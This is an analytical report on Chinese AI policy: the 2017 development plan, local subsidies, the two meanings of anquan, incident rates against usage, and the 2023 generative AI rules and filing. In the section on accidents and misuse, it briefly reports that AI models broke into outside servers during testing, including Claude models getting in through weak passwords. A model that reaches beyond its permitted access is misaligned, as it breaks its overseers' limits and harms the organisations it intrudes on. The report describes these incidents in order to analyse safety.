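# Chinese AI development policy since 2017: speed, safety and comparison with the West

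## How China makes AI policy and how speed can affect safety

China has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make China a world centre of AI by 2030. Since then, Chinese companies have built models close to the global frontier, local governments have subsidised their use, and regulators have written some of the world's first binding rules on algorithms and chatbots. The balance between promotion and control has shifted several times. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership loosens control when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Some observers suspect that the pace of development makes AI accidents more likely in China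 than in the West.

### The agencies

Below the State Council, five bodies handle most AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and receives the filings companies must make before launching a public AI service. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the push for AI adoption. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy and approves vehicles for sale. The Ministry of Science and Technology led implementation of the 2017 plan and has since worked mainly on research and research ethics. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical tests behind many of the rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks it as the country's most influential AI standards body.

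According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry led AI policy until about 2020, the CAC dominated until late 2022, and the NDRC gained influence afterwards, when growth slowed and the leadership wanted AI to help the economy. One sign of the NDRC's rise was that it signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC, because Chinese officials read the order of signatures as a ranking.

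### From a national plan to a company's decision

A plan sets goals and tells lower officials to pursue them. In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions" addressed to every provincial government and central ministry. The State Council wanted adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It told the NDRC to coordinate the work and the regions to adapt it to local conditions. Three days after publication, an NDRC official named some of the funding sources, including central budget investment and local government bonds, as China Daily (2025) reported.

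Ministries then write programmes for their own fields. MIIT and seven other central bodies issued the one for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). It set targets for 2027, including 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical uses. It also encouraged local governments to offer "compute vouchers", public money that covers part of a company's bill for renting computing power.

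Most of the cash reaches companies through the next level of government down. In July 2026, Shanghai offered up to 40 million yuan (about $6 million) towards rented computing power for industrial models, and up to 5 million yuan towards using another company's model, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). Much smaller governments do the same. Haizhu, a district of the southern city of Guangzhou, opened its own AI development bureau in December 2025 (Xinhua, 2025). By August 2026 it was offering to pay up to half of what a company spends on running or tuning models, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports that only companies that have registered a model or an algorithm can claim this money. This matters for safety because the subsidy rewards companies for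 going through the regulator's procedure as well as for using more AI.

At the last step, a private manufacturer decides on commercial grounds whether a discounted tool is worth having. State-owned companies have less freedom to choose. The commission that supervises them runs its own "AI+" campaign, and China Daily has reported a call for them to invest more in computing power.

Beijing does not design all of this in detail. A month before the State Council published its opinions, Singer and Sheehan called AI Plus a "policy meme", a slogan that officials everywhere can use to raise money for whatever they can present under it. Ideas also pass from local governments to the centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). That was a month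 before the State Council's opinions and about five months before the ministries recommended vouchers to everyone else.

Two large studies of official texts help explain why a signal from the central government can prompt so much activity. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the paragraphs of 337,038 central documents into five categories by how firmly they instruct local officials, from prohibition through deliberate vagueness to firm requirement. On that scale, an instruction to adapt AI Plus to local conditions counts as permission to improvise. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) examines three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identifies about 768,000 as industrial policy. The central government issued only 13% of these, while provinces issued 45% and cities 39%. Cities tended to back industries that higher levels of government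 had already chosen, especially where local leaders faced more political competition. This led to duplication and overcapacity. Something similar may be happening in AI, as *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide rush to build data centres amid worries about overbuilding.

### Why a plan is not a regulation

A company that ignores the 70% target breaks no law. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, distinguishes legislation (laws, State Council regulations, and the formal rules of ministries and local governments) from the far larger mass of other official documents. In 2018 the State Council forbade authorities to use these lesser documents to create licences or penalties that have no basis in law. In practice, however, officials treat many of them as binding, and foreign companies have long complained about uneven enforcement. Companies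 hoping for subsidies also have good reason to follow a plan even if they face no penalty for ignoring it.

Binding rules on AI came later than the plans. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, dates the first major one to December 2021, when the CAC and three other bodies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees in a feed. The provisions required companies to register certain algorithms and assess their own security. Later rules on synthetic media and generative AI reused the registry. China still has no general AI law, though Sheehan thought in 2023 that a draft might appear that year or the next. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, 2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 an NDRC official was still promising to speed up the legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

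### Anquan

English readers can easily misjudge these promises because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The translator of the State Council's opinions chose between the two case by case and said so in a note. In official language, state security also includes the Communist Party's hold on power. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, treats protecting that hold as the concept's primary goal.

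A recurring formula in Chinese AI policy is that development and security (*anquan*) must advance together. MIIT's factory programme tells officials to "coordinate development with security", and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* puts "equal emphasis" on the two. The formula can support either caution or haste. The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* warns that risks could spiral if innovation outruns governance. Policy advisers, however, like to quote a Party saying, translated in Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, falling behind the United States is itself an *anquan* problem.

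Two requirements show how widely the meanings of *anquan* can differ. MIIT's programme provides for public-road trials and *anquan* assessments of cars with autonomous driving functions, where the hazard is a crash. A standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 main *anquan* risks. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, points out that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

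Analysts disagree about which meaning of *anquan* is becoming more important. Sheehan notes that in July 2024 the Party's leaders grouped AI oversight with food, drug and biological safety in a major policy decision, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He infers that they had large-scale public dangers in mind. The China Media Project argues that political control still comes first in the tests companies must pass. The two readings rest on different documents, and both can be right. But passing an *anquan* test may mainly be evidence that a Chinese model handles political questions as the authorities wish, rather than that it is unlikely to cause accidents.

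### Three kinds of speed

"Fast" is also ambiguous. A country can be quick to reach new capabilities, release models to the public, or spread them into daily use, and each kind of speed affects safety differently.

A new capability can bring a hazard that nobody has tested for. For instance, a model that learns to find flaws in software is useful both to people who want to exploit them and to people who want to fix them. Policy affects how fast new capabilities are developed mainly through research funding and access to chips, which is why the United States has restricted exports of advanced processors to China.

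Release speed is the time between finishing a model and offering it to the public. A shorter gap leaves testers less chance to find faults. China's filing procedure directly affects this gap, and the number of filings gives a rough measure of how much reaches the market. The CAC accepted filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. Beijing alone had completed filings for 259 large models by late July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). These counts don't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

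Diffusion, the spread of AI into use, exposes a model to people and tasks its developer never tested it with. A small trial is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million uses, but the same fault can occur daily in a mass-market product. Vouchers and percentage targets mainly encourage faster diffusion. Average daily use in China rose from 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to *People's Daily* figures that Chen cites in the article on Guangdong.

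AI use can spread quickly even when model capability is not advancing. Singer and Sheehan observe that cheap open models let a province build local applications without training its own frontier model. A country could also lead in capability but adopt AI slowly.

### Accidents, misuse, near misses and test results

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer records. If the agent misreads an instruction and deletes them, that is an accident. If a thief tricks the agent into copying them out, that is misuse, and the agent may have worked as its makers intended. If an employee cancels the delete command in time, that is a near miss. If testers watch the agent wipe a dummy database, that is a laboratory result, which is evidence of what the model tends to do but has harmed nobody.

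Accidents, misuse, near misses and laboratory results have different causes, though headlines often group them together. The amount of misuse depends on how many people want to do harm, while a laboratory result depends on how hard the testers pushed the system. Most near misses go unrecorded. All incident records count accidents and misuse, but only some include near misses.

Some laboratory tests of AI models have become real incidents because the models reached real systems. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 evaluations of its Claude models and found three, or roughly one in 47,000, in which a model had got into another organisation's systems, by means such as weak passwords. Most reports of AI incidents don't include the total needed to calculate such a rate. Phoenix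 cites both cases as reasons for China to act.

### Use, rate and the number of incidents

The claim under examination is that faster AI development leads to more dangerous incidents, and that this describes China better than it describes the United States or Europe. A bare count of incidents cannot settle it, because the count mixes two quantities:

number of incidents = amount of use × incidents per use

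Diffusion increases the use of AI almost by definition. The main dispute is over how haste affects the rate at which things go wrong. Skipped tests and untrained users raise that rate, while experience lowers it, because developers can only repair faults that someone has run into. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen when use doubles.

| Case | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Incidents |
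|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| Use doubles, rate unchanged | 20 million | 10 | 200 |
| Use doubles, rate falls by 30% | 20 million | 7 | 140 |
| Use doubles, rate falls by 60% | 20 million | 4 | 80 |

In the last row, incidents fall by 20%, because twice the use at 40% of the old rate gives 80% of the old total. In the row above, each use is safer but more people are harmed, so a critic and a defender of the same policy could both cite that result truthfully. A fast developer can therefore have more or fewer incidents, and can have more even when the rate per use falls.

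Token use in China rose about 1,400-fold in a little over two years. The number of incidents per token would have had to fall by more than 99.9% to keep the total level. A rise in incidents is therefore largely to be expected, whether Chinese developers are careless or careful.

Tokens are a poor unit for most purposes, however. An agent uses thousands of them to read a long file for a single task, so a shift towards agents lowers the rate of harm per token without improving safety. Distance driven is a better unit for cars, and completed tasks for agents. A comparison between countries needs to use the same unit and the same threshold of harm for each, or a chatbot giving the wrong train time will count as much as a fatal crash.

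## The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council completed the 2017 plan on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls et al., 2020) calls it the first national policy to set a unified strategy for AI, rather than treat it as one tool among many. A narrower programme for the AI industry had come out 14 months earlier, and many of its projects reappear in the plan.

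### Origins

In May 2016 the NDRC, the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC issued a three-year AI programme under "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread online technology through traditional industries. The programme, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, lists nine kinds of project, from shared training data to smart homes, cars, drones and robots. The four agencies wanted Chinese AI to reach international levels by 2018 and to serve a market of the order of 100 billion yuan. They asked for cybersecurity and privacy standards and better safety management of drones, but did not mention liability or ethics.

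Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game invented in China. More than 280 million people in China watched the match live. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The month after the match, Chinese military researchers held a workshop on what it meant for command decisions.

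American policy may have served as a model for the plan as well as prompting it. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and some analysts saw enough similarities between those reports and the plan to conclude that the Chinese drafters knew them well. Ding finds this conclusion reasonable but warns of the common bias of assuming that other governments interpret events as one's own would.

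In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says China must build a "first-mover advantage". It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, although the country ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and was strong in speech and image recognition.

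### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set goals for technology, industry and regulation at each of three dates.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws, ethics and safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
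| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First set of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

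Ding reads the yuan figures as gross output, meaning sales to final users plus sales to other industries. A chip sold to a robot maker therefore counts once as a chip and again within the price of the robot. The State Council did not define the limits of the core industry. Based on the 2016 programme, Ding places general-purpose work such as chips, sensors and computer vision in the core, and smart cars, wearable devices and robots among the related industries. One market research firm expected the whole Chinese AI industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the first target would require tenfold growth in three years.

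### The main tasks and military use

Most of the document is a list of things to build. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) counts 530 English words on strategic objectives and 6,704 on tasks. These fall into six groups:

- research, including basic theory, shared software platforms and the recruitment of scientists
- AI in business, from factories and finance to fisheries
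- AI in public services, courts, cities and policing
- joint civilian and military development
- networks, data stores and supercomputers
- a large state research project, with links to existing science programmes

The State Council also tied AI closely to political control. In the opening part of the plan, it expected the technology to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. It thus treated AI as a means of protecting *anquan* as well as a possible threat to it.

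The State Council wanted regular contact between universities, companies and the arms industry, with technology passing both ways between civilian and military users. It listed command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment as uses for AI, and wanted civilian advances "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". Civilian and military users were to share research platforms and develop common standards. The military section sets no dates or targets in yuan. It also does not require testing or human control of weapons, making it the plan's clearest case of speed without a matching safeguard.

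Analysts disagree about how much weight the plan's military aims deserve. Roberts and colleagues say the plan calls for "leapfrog developments" in military capability, and connect this with China's long-standing search for ways to offset a US defence budget about three times as large as its own. In the plan itself, however, the State Council applies the phrase to national competitiveness in general. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers, one of the plan's translators, points out that military modernisation was one goal among many, along with cheaper healthcare for an ageing population and better city transport. Kania, another translator, thought the army would try to use civilian breakthroughs but might struggle to adapt them.

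### Provisions on risk

In the plan's opening section, the State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations, and said China therefore had to ensure the technology's "safe, reliable, and controllable development" ("safe" translates *anquan*). Two later sections describe what this would require.

On law and ethics, the State Council wanted research into civil and criminal responsibility for what AI systems do, and a "traceability and accountability system" so that investigators could trace harm to whoever was responsible. It also wanted a code of conduct for AI product designers, assessments of possible hazards, and plans for emergencies. Rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots would come first because these were closest to wide use. The State Council wanted them quickly "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology",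 so safety law was partly a way to deploy AI faster.

The other section concerns supervision and evaluation. Regulators would hold developers accountable for design and separately supervise how products were used, covering the whole process from algorithm to use. Evaluators would examine a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why it produces a given result). The State Council also called for test platforms, security certification, an early-warning mechanism and heavier penalties for abusing data or invading privacy. Triolo and Webster, writing with Creemers and Kania less than two weeks after the plan's publication, called the attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

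China scheduled safety institutions alongside growth from the start, but the plan's industry targets are much more precise than its safety targets. It sets six monetary targets for industry, each with a deadline. The safety targets also have deadlines, but they name no law and set no minimum number of tests, limit on accidents or budget. An official in 2025 could compare an output figure with the target of 400 billion yuan, but could defend almost any collection of rules as the "initial establishment" of a legal system. The plan also names no regulator to run the evaluation system, and it gives the job of promoting AI law to the same science-reform group that was to coordinate the plan as a whole.

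The gap widened in the first detailed follow-up, MIIT's action plan for 2018 to 2020, which the ministry issued in December 2017. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) includes these targets for 2020:

| Product | Target |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in complex scenes | Over 97% of faces detected, over 90% correctly identified |
| Diagnosis from medical images | Over 95% of common diseases detected, under 1% false negatives, under 5% false positives |
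| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Over 85% accuracy |
| Chips for neural networks | 128 trillion operations a second |

For testing and security, MIIT asked only for an "initial framework". Some product targets do affect safety, since missing a tumour harms the patient, but MIIT appears to have set them in a hurry. On the usual definitions, a false-negative rate under 1% already means detecting more than 99% of cases, which makes the 95% detection target redundant.

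Officials who had to report progress every year had much more to report on growth than on safety. In the plan's defense, laws are harder to count than revenue, and in 2017 few people knew how to test an AI system for danger. The financial targets were also less exact than they looked, because the core industry was vaguely defined.

### Money, local rivalry and chosen companies

The State Council attached no budget to the plan. It wanted public money to guide private investment, and the market to take the leading role. MacroPolo compares the text to a "wish list" that ambitious local officials could pick from to suit their area. It contrasts the plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state companies built, at a cost of around $360 billion.

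Local officials responded by buying AI products and funding AI companies. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered each company that moved in 5 million yuan in research subsidies. MacroPolo expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption nationwide, and thought the leadership had accepted this in exchange for faster adoption.

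Much of the money came through an existing system of state venture capital funds, which the 2017 plan redirected towards AI. China had begun to build these funds in 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 an average of 238 new ones appeared each year, according to Singer and Sheehan. Because state funds were less concentrated on the coast than private ones, they could also finance companies in inland regions that private investors ignored. The total is unknown. CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, put national and local spending in the tens of billions of dollars, and noted that at least two regional governments had each promised 100 billion yuan, though this is not necessarily what they spent.

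Rivalry between provinces inflated the plan's ambitions. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, found that only 11 of the 31 provincial-level governments had published a 2020 target for the core industry, but those targets totalled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. Shanghai alone aimed for 100 billion. Local governments offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to the same companies, and some companies relabelled ordinary products as AI to get the money. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that put the share of "fake" AI companies at 90% or even 99%. That estimate is too rough to rely on, but it suggests that some governments did little to check what they were funding. Roberts and colleagues add that local politicians expected Beijing to rescue failed projects, which gave them less reason to be careful.

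The central government also endorsed a few "national champions". It assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical image analysis to Tencent. In return for working on state priorities, a champion could expect easier finance, preference in contract bidding and sometimes protection of its market share. Unlike many earlier champions, these companies were already successful, and they kept competing in one another's fields. MacroPolo thought the title mostly recognised the position they had already reached.

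Regulation stayed light while all this went on, in what Singer and Sheehan call the "Go-Go Era" of 2017 to early 2020.

### The jump in start-up funding

Chinese companies received 48% of worldwide investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016, while the United States took 38%, according to CB Insights, a company that tracks venture capital. China Daily reports CB Insights' worldwide total for 2017 as $15.2 billion, up 141% from 2016. By these figures, investment in Chinese AI start-ups rose from about $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion.

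It is hard to credit the plan with China's lead in AI start-up funding in 2017, because the State Council published it on 20 July, when more than half the year had gone, and investors usually negotiate large deals for months. The United States still had more start-ups and more deals, so China's lead came from larger investments. A few of these can change China's share considerably, since a single $100 million round equalled about two-thirds of a percentage point. Peng (2018), in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, names two chip designers, Cambricon and Horizon, that each raised that amount. Peng also reports 20 deals with American backing, twice as many as in 2016, and American investors had no duty to follow Chinese policy.

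Later investment figures also count against a simple effect. The plan remained in force, but South China Morning Post's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* shows that China's share of the money fell after 2017. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check*, which uses a different count, put the United States back in first place in 2018 with 52.3%. Zeng cites figures showing that total investment in China's AI industry fell by more than a third in 2019.

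The plan may still have encouraged investment. Beijing had shown its interest before July, notably in February 2017, when it added AI to its list of major state research projects, and some investors may have anticipated more support. Others may have hurried to close deals in the autumn. Monthly investment figures would help to separate these effects from a boom that was already under way, which the annual totals cannot do.

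### Results against the targets

Whether China met its 2020 industry target of 150 billion yuan depends on whose figures are used. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) quotes a figure from a vice-minister of MIIT that would have had to triple within a year to reach the target. Independent estimates were similar, and Zeng cites one of 57 billion yuan for 2019. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) reports a forecast by the Internet Society of China that was less than half the target.

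The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, valued the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019 (Xinhua, 2021). That implies about 263 billion yuan in 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure for the core industry, so the two counts must have covered different things.

In March 2026, the minister of industry announced that China's core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). This was three times the plan's target for that year and more than its target for 2030. In December 2026, an MIIT official again gave a figure above 1.2 trillion, with the number of companies up from 6,200 to more than 6,600 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). However, a second institute under the same ministry put the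 2025 revenue of the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan (Ma, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, 2026).

If the vice-minister's 51 billion and the minister's 1.2 trillion measured the same industry, it grew by about 69% a year for six years. CAICT's growth rates were much lower, at 15% for 2020 and 24% for 2024. Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) gives CAICT's total for 2024 as more than 900 billion yuan, which is consistent with 1.2 trillion a year later. The recent official figures therefore seem to continue CAICT's broader count. By that count, China reached twice its 2020 target and three times its 2025 target. By the narrower count, it probably missed the 2020 target, and the 2025 target remains untested. The industry has clearly grown very fast, but how well it did against the targets depends a good deal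 on how the industry is defined.

The technological goals are harder to judge. On Ding's index of AI potential, which combined measures of chips, data, research and companies, China scored 17 and the United States 33 in early 2018. By the early 2020s Chinese companies led the world market in facial recognition, which fits the goal of leading in some applications. Many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up in AI generally, until the release of the American chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in language models. Singer and Sheehan date China's return to the frontier to early 2025, near the end of the plan's second stage.

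The plan's safety targets are worded so vaguely that failure to meet them is almost impossible to prove. China issued its first major binding rules on AI in December 2021, a year after the 2020 deadline, although the 2020 target also covered softer norms and policies. Together with later rules on synthetic media and generative AI, they reasonably count as the "initial establishment" of AI law by 2025. The number of rules does not show whether regulators could by then "control" AI in any stronger sense.

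### Did the plan direct China's progress?

Many foreign analysts saw the plan as a master plan. According to a 2019 report for the US Congress, quoted by Zeng, most analysts saw a "unified, whole-of-government effort" that gave China an advantage. This view is partly right. The central government did promote specific kinds of AI chip, fund military work and choose national champions, and state funds reached places that private investors had neglected.

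Zeng argues instead that Beijing raised existing local initiatives to national level, and that local governments then used the national slogan to ask for money. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans between them. All 14 issued more after the State Council released its plan in July 2017, but many of these continued or modified the old ones under a fashionable name. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that large Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

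A weakness of Zeng's count is that the example given of an early local plan is Guangdong's programme for "intelligent manufacturing". If that counts as AI policy, Zeng uses the label almost as loosely as the companies Zeng criticises. An early start also doesn't rule out a later push, since a province with a small programme may have spent far more once Beijing had made AI a way for officials to stand out.

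Rivalry inside the central government still supports Zeng's view, because a command economy for AI would have needed clearer lines of responsibility. Four agencies had shared the 2016 programme, but the State Council put the office for the 2017 plan inside the science ministry. Triolo and Webster saw the plan as a waning ministry's attempt to stay relevant. When the office opened four months later, 15 government bodies were involved.

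The evidence suggests that the plan worked more as a signal than as a set of orders, except in chips and defence, where the state was a main customer or investor. The Carnegie Endowment describes AI Plus, the successor policy of 2025, as a repeat of the same method. If the pressure to move fast came largely from competing cities and profit-seeking companies, Beijing could not restrain it with a policy document as easily as it could encourage it. The competition also favoured growth over caution, because a mayor could show superiors a new AI park and a revenue figure more easily than the results of careful testing.

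### The plan in American politics

American officials and executives paid most attention to the headline goal. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and, by 2030, "dominate the industries of AI." He was presenting the State Council's aims for those years as a forecast. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) quotes his warning at the start.

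Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. It says Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI with general human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Schmidt cited China's plans and progress when it called for a fivefold increase in military spending on AI.

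The State Council wrote of international competition and first-mover advantage in the plan's opening paragraphs, so the idea of an AI race did not come only from the United States. But Creemers remarked in August 2017 that the plan was "not a moonshot", because it lacked a single clear objective. Its inclusion of fields as varied as parcel sorting and smart fisheries supports this.

The comparison with China soon became an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". By then China's government had set a 2025 deadline for its own AI laws.

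## The 2023 rules for generative AI

China's rules for chatbots grew out of two earlier regulations on online content. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, originated in 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because software was choosing what their users read. Sheehan describes how, during the drafting, reports on food couriers' dangerous schedules led regulators to add protections for workers. The provisions also gave users the right to switch off recommendations. Companies had ten working days after launch to register their algorithms, so the registry at first recorded services that were already online.

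The rules on "deep synthesis" cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. They require providers to label content that might mislead the public and to register users under their real names. Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a milder alternative to "deepfake". The CAC and two ministries completed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

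### From the draft to the Interim Measures

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation for generative AI, open for comment until 10 May. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023), the CAC and six other regulators issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 July. It took effect on 15 August. The table compares the two texts as given in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

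| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
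| Assessment and filing | All public services | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fine, but officials can suspend a service |

The changes on accuracy mattered most to developers. A language model generates answers from patterns in its training data, which may include billions of pages with mistakes in them, so no developer can guarantee that every answer is true. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. In July the regulators replaced the requirement to guarantee accuracy with a duty to make an effort to achieve it. A false answer therefore no longer breaks the rule by itself, although it still may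 if it is harmful or defamatory.

The change of scope is less clear than it looks in English, because the Chinese draft can also be read as covering research only if it leads to a public service. The final text removed this ambiguity by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that this excludes internal applications as well as research. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it on its own systems without falling under the Interim Measures, though other laws, such as the cybersecurity law, still apply. The exemption would also cover accidents during testing, such as the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

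The regulators gave up very little on politics. Both versions require providers to follow "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. The final version also added a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules. The regulators mainly softened the requirements on factual accuracy, the part of the draft most relevant to preventing accidents, although a standard that nobody could meet would probably have prevented few accidents.

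Several groups had pressed for the changes. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* mentions public statements by companies and legal experts during the comment period. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, many of which appeared in the final text. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied privately for similar changes. Youth unemployment, which reached 21.3% in June 2023, helped their case, as did the American chip controls introduced in October 2022, which threatened to hold Chinese developers back further. Because Baidu lobbied in private, its influence is hard to compare with that of the scholars or of the NDRC, which signed the final version but not the draft.

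### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The Interim Measures give little detail about what happens next. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* is the fullest account, written by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and the procedure kept changing, but it usually went roughly as follows.

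1. The company enters the chatbot in the algorithm registry left over from the 2022 rules. Lawyers regard this as largely a formality.
2. Because the public will use the chatbot, the company also begins a separate filing for large models. It sends the Zhejiang office of the CAC a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
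3. The company creates accounts through which officials can try the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside testers for this.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. Once the officials are satisfied, the CAC accepts the filing and publishes it, and the company can launch.

Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)* reports that the major app stores also began to review generative AI apps for compliance before listing them.

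Specialists disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has cited lawyers who say that many companies now only register their assessments with local offices. But officials who can keep a chatbot offline until they approve of its answers have the main power of a licensing authority. One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies cannot really fail. They adjust their models and try again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

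### What the tests measure

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* set out the tests in February 2024. Companies that assessed themselves needed their legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legality to sign the report. All the thresholds below come from the national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Compliance is formally voluntary, but developers use the standard to prepare their filing documents.

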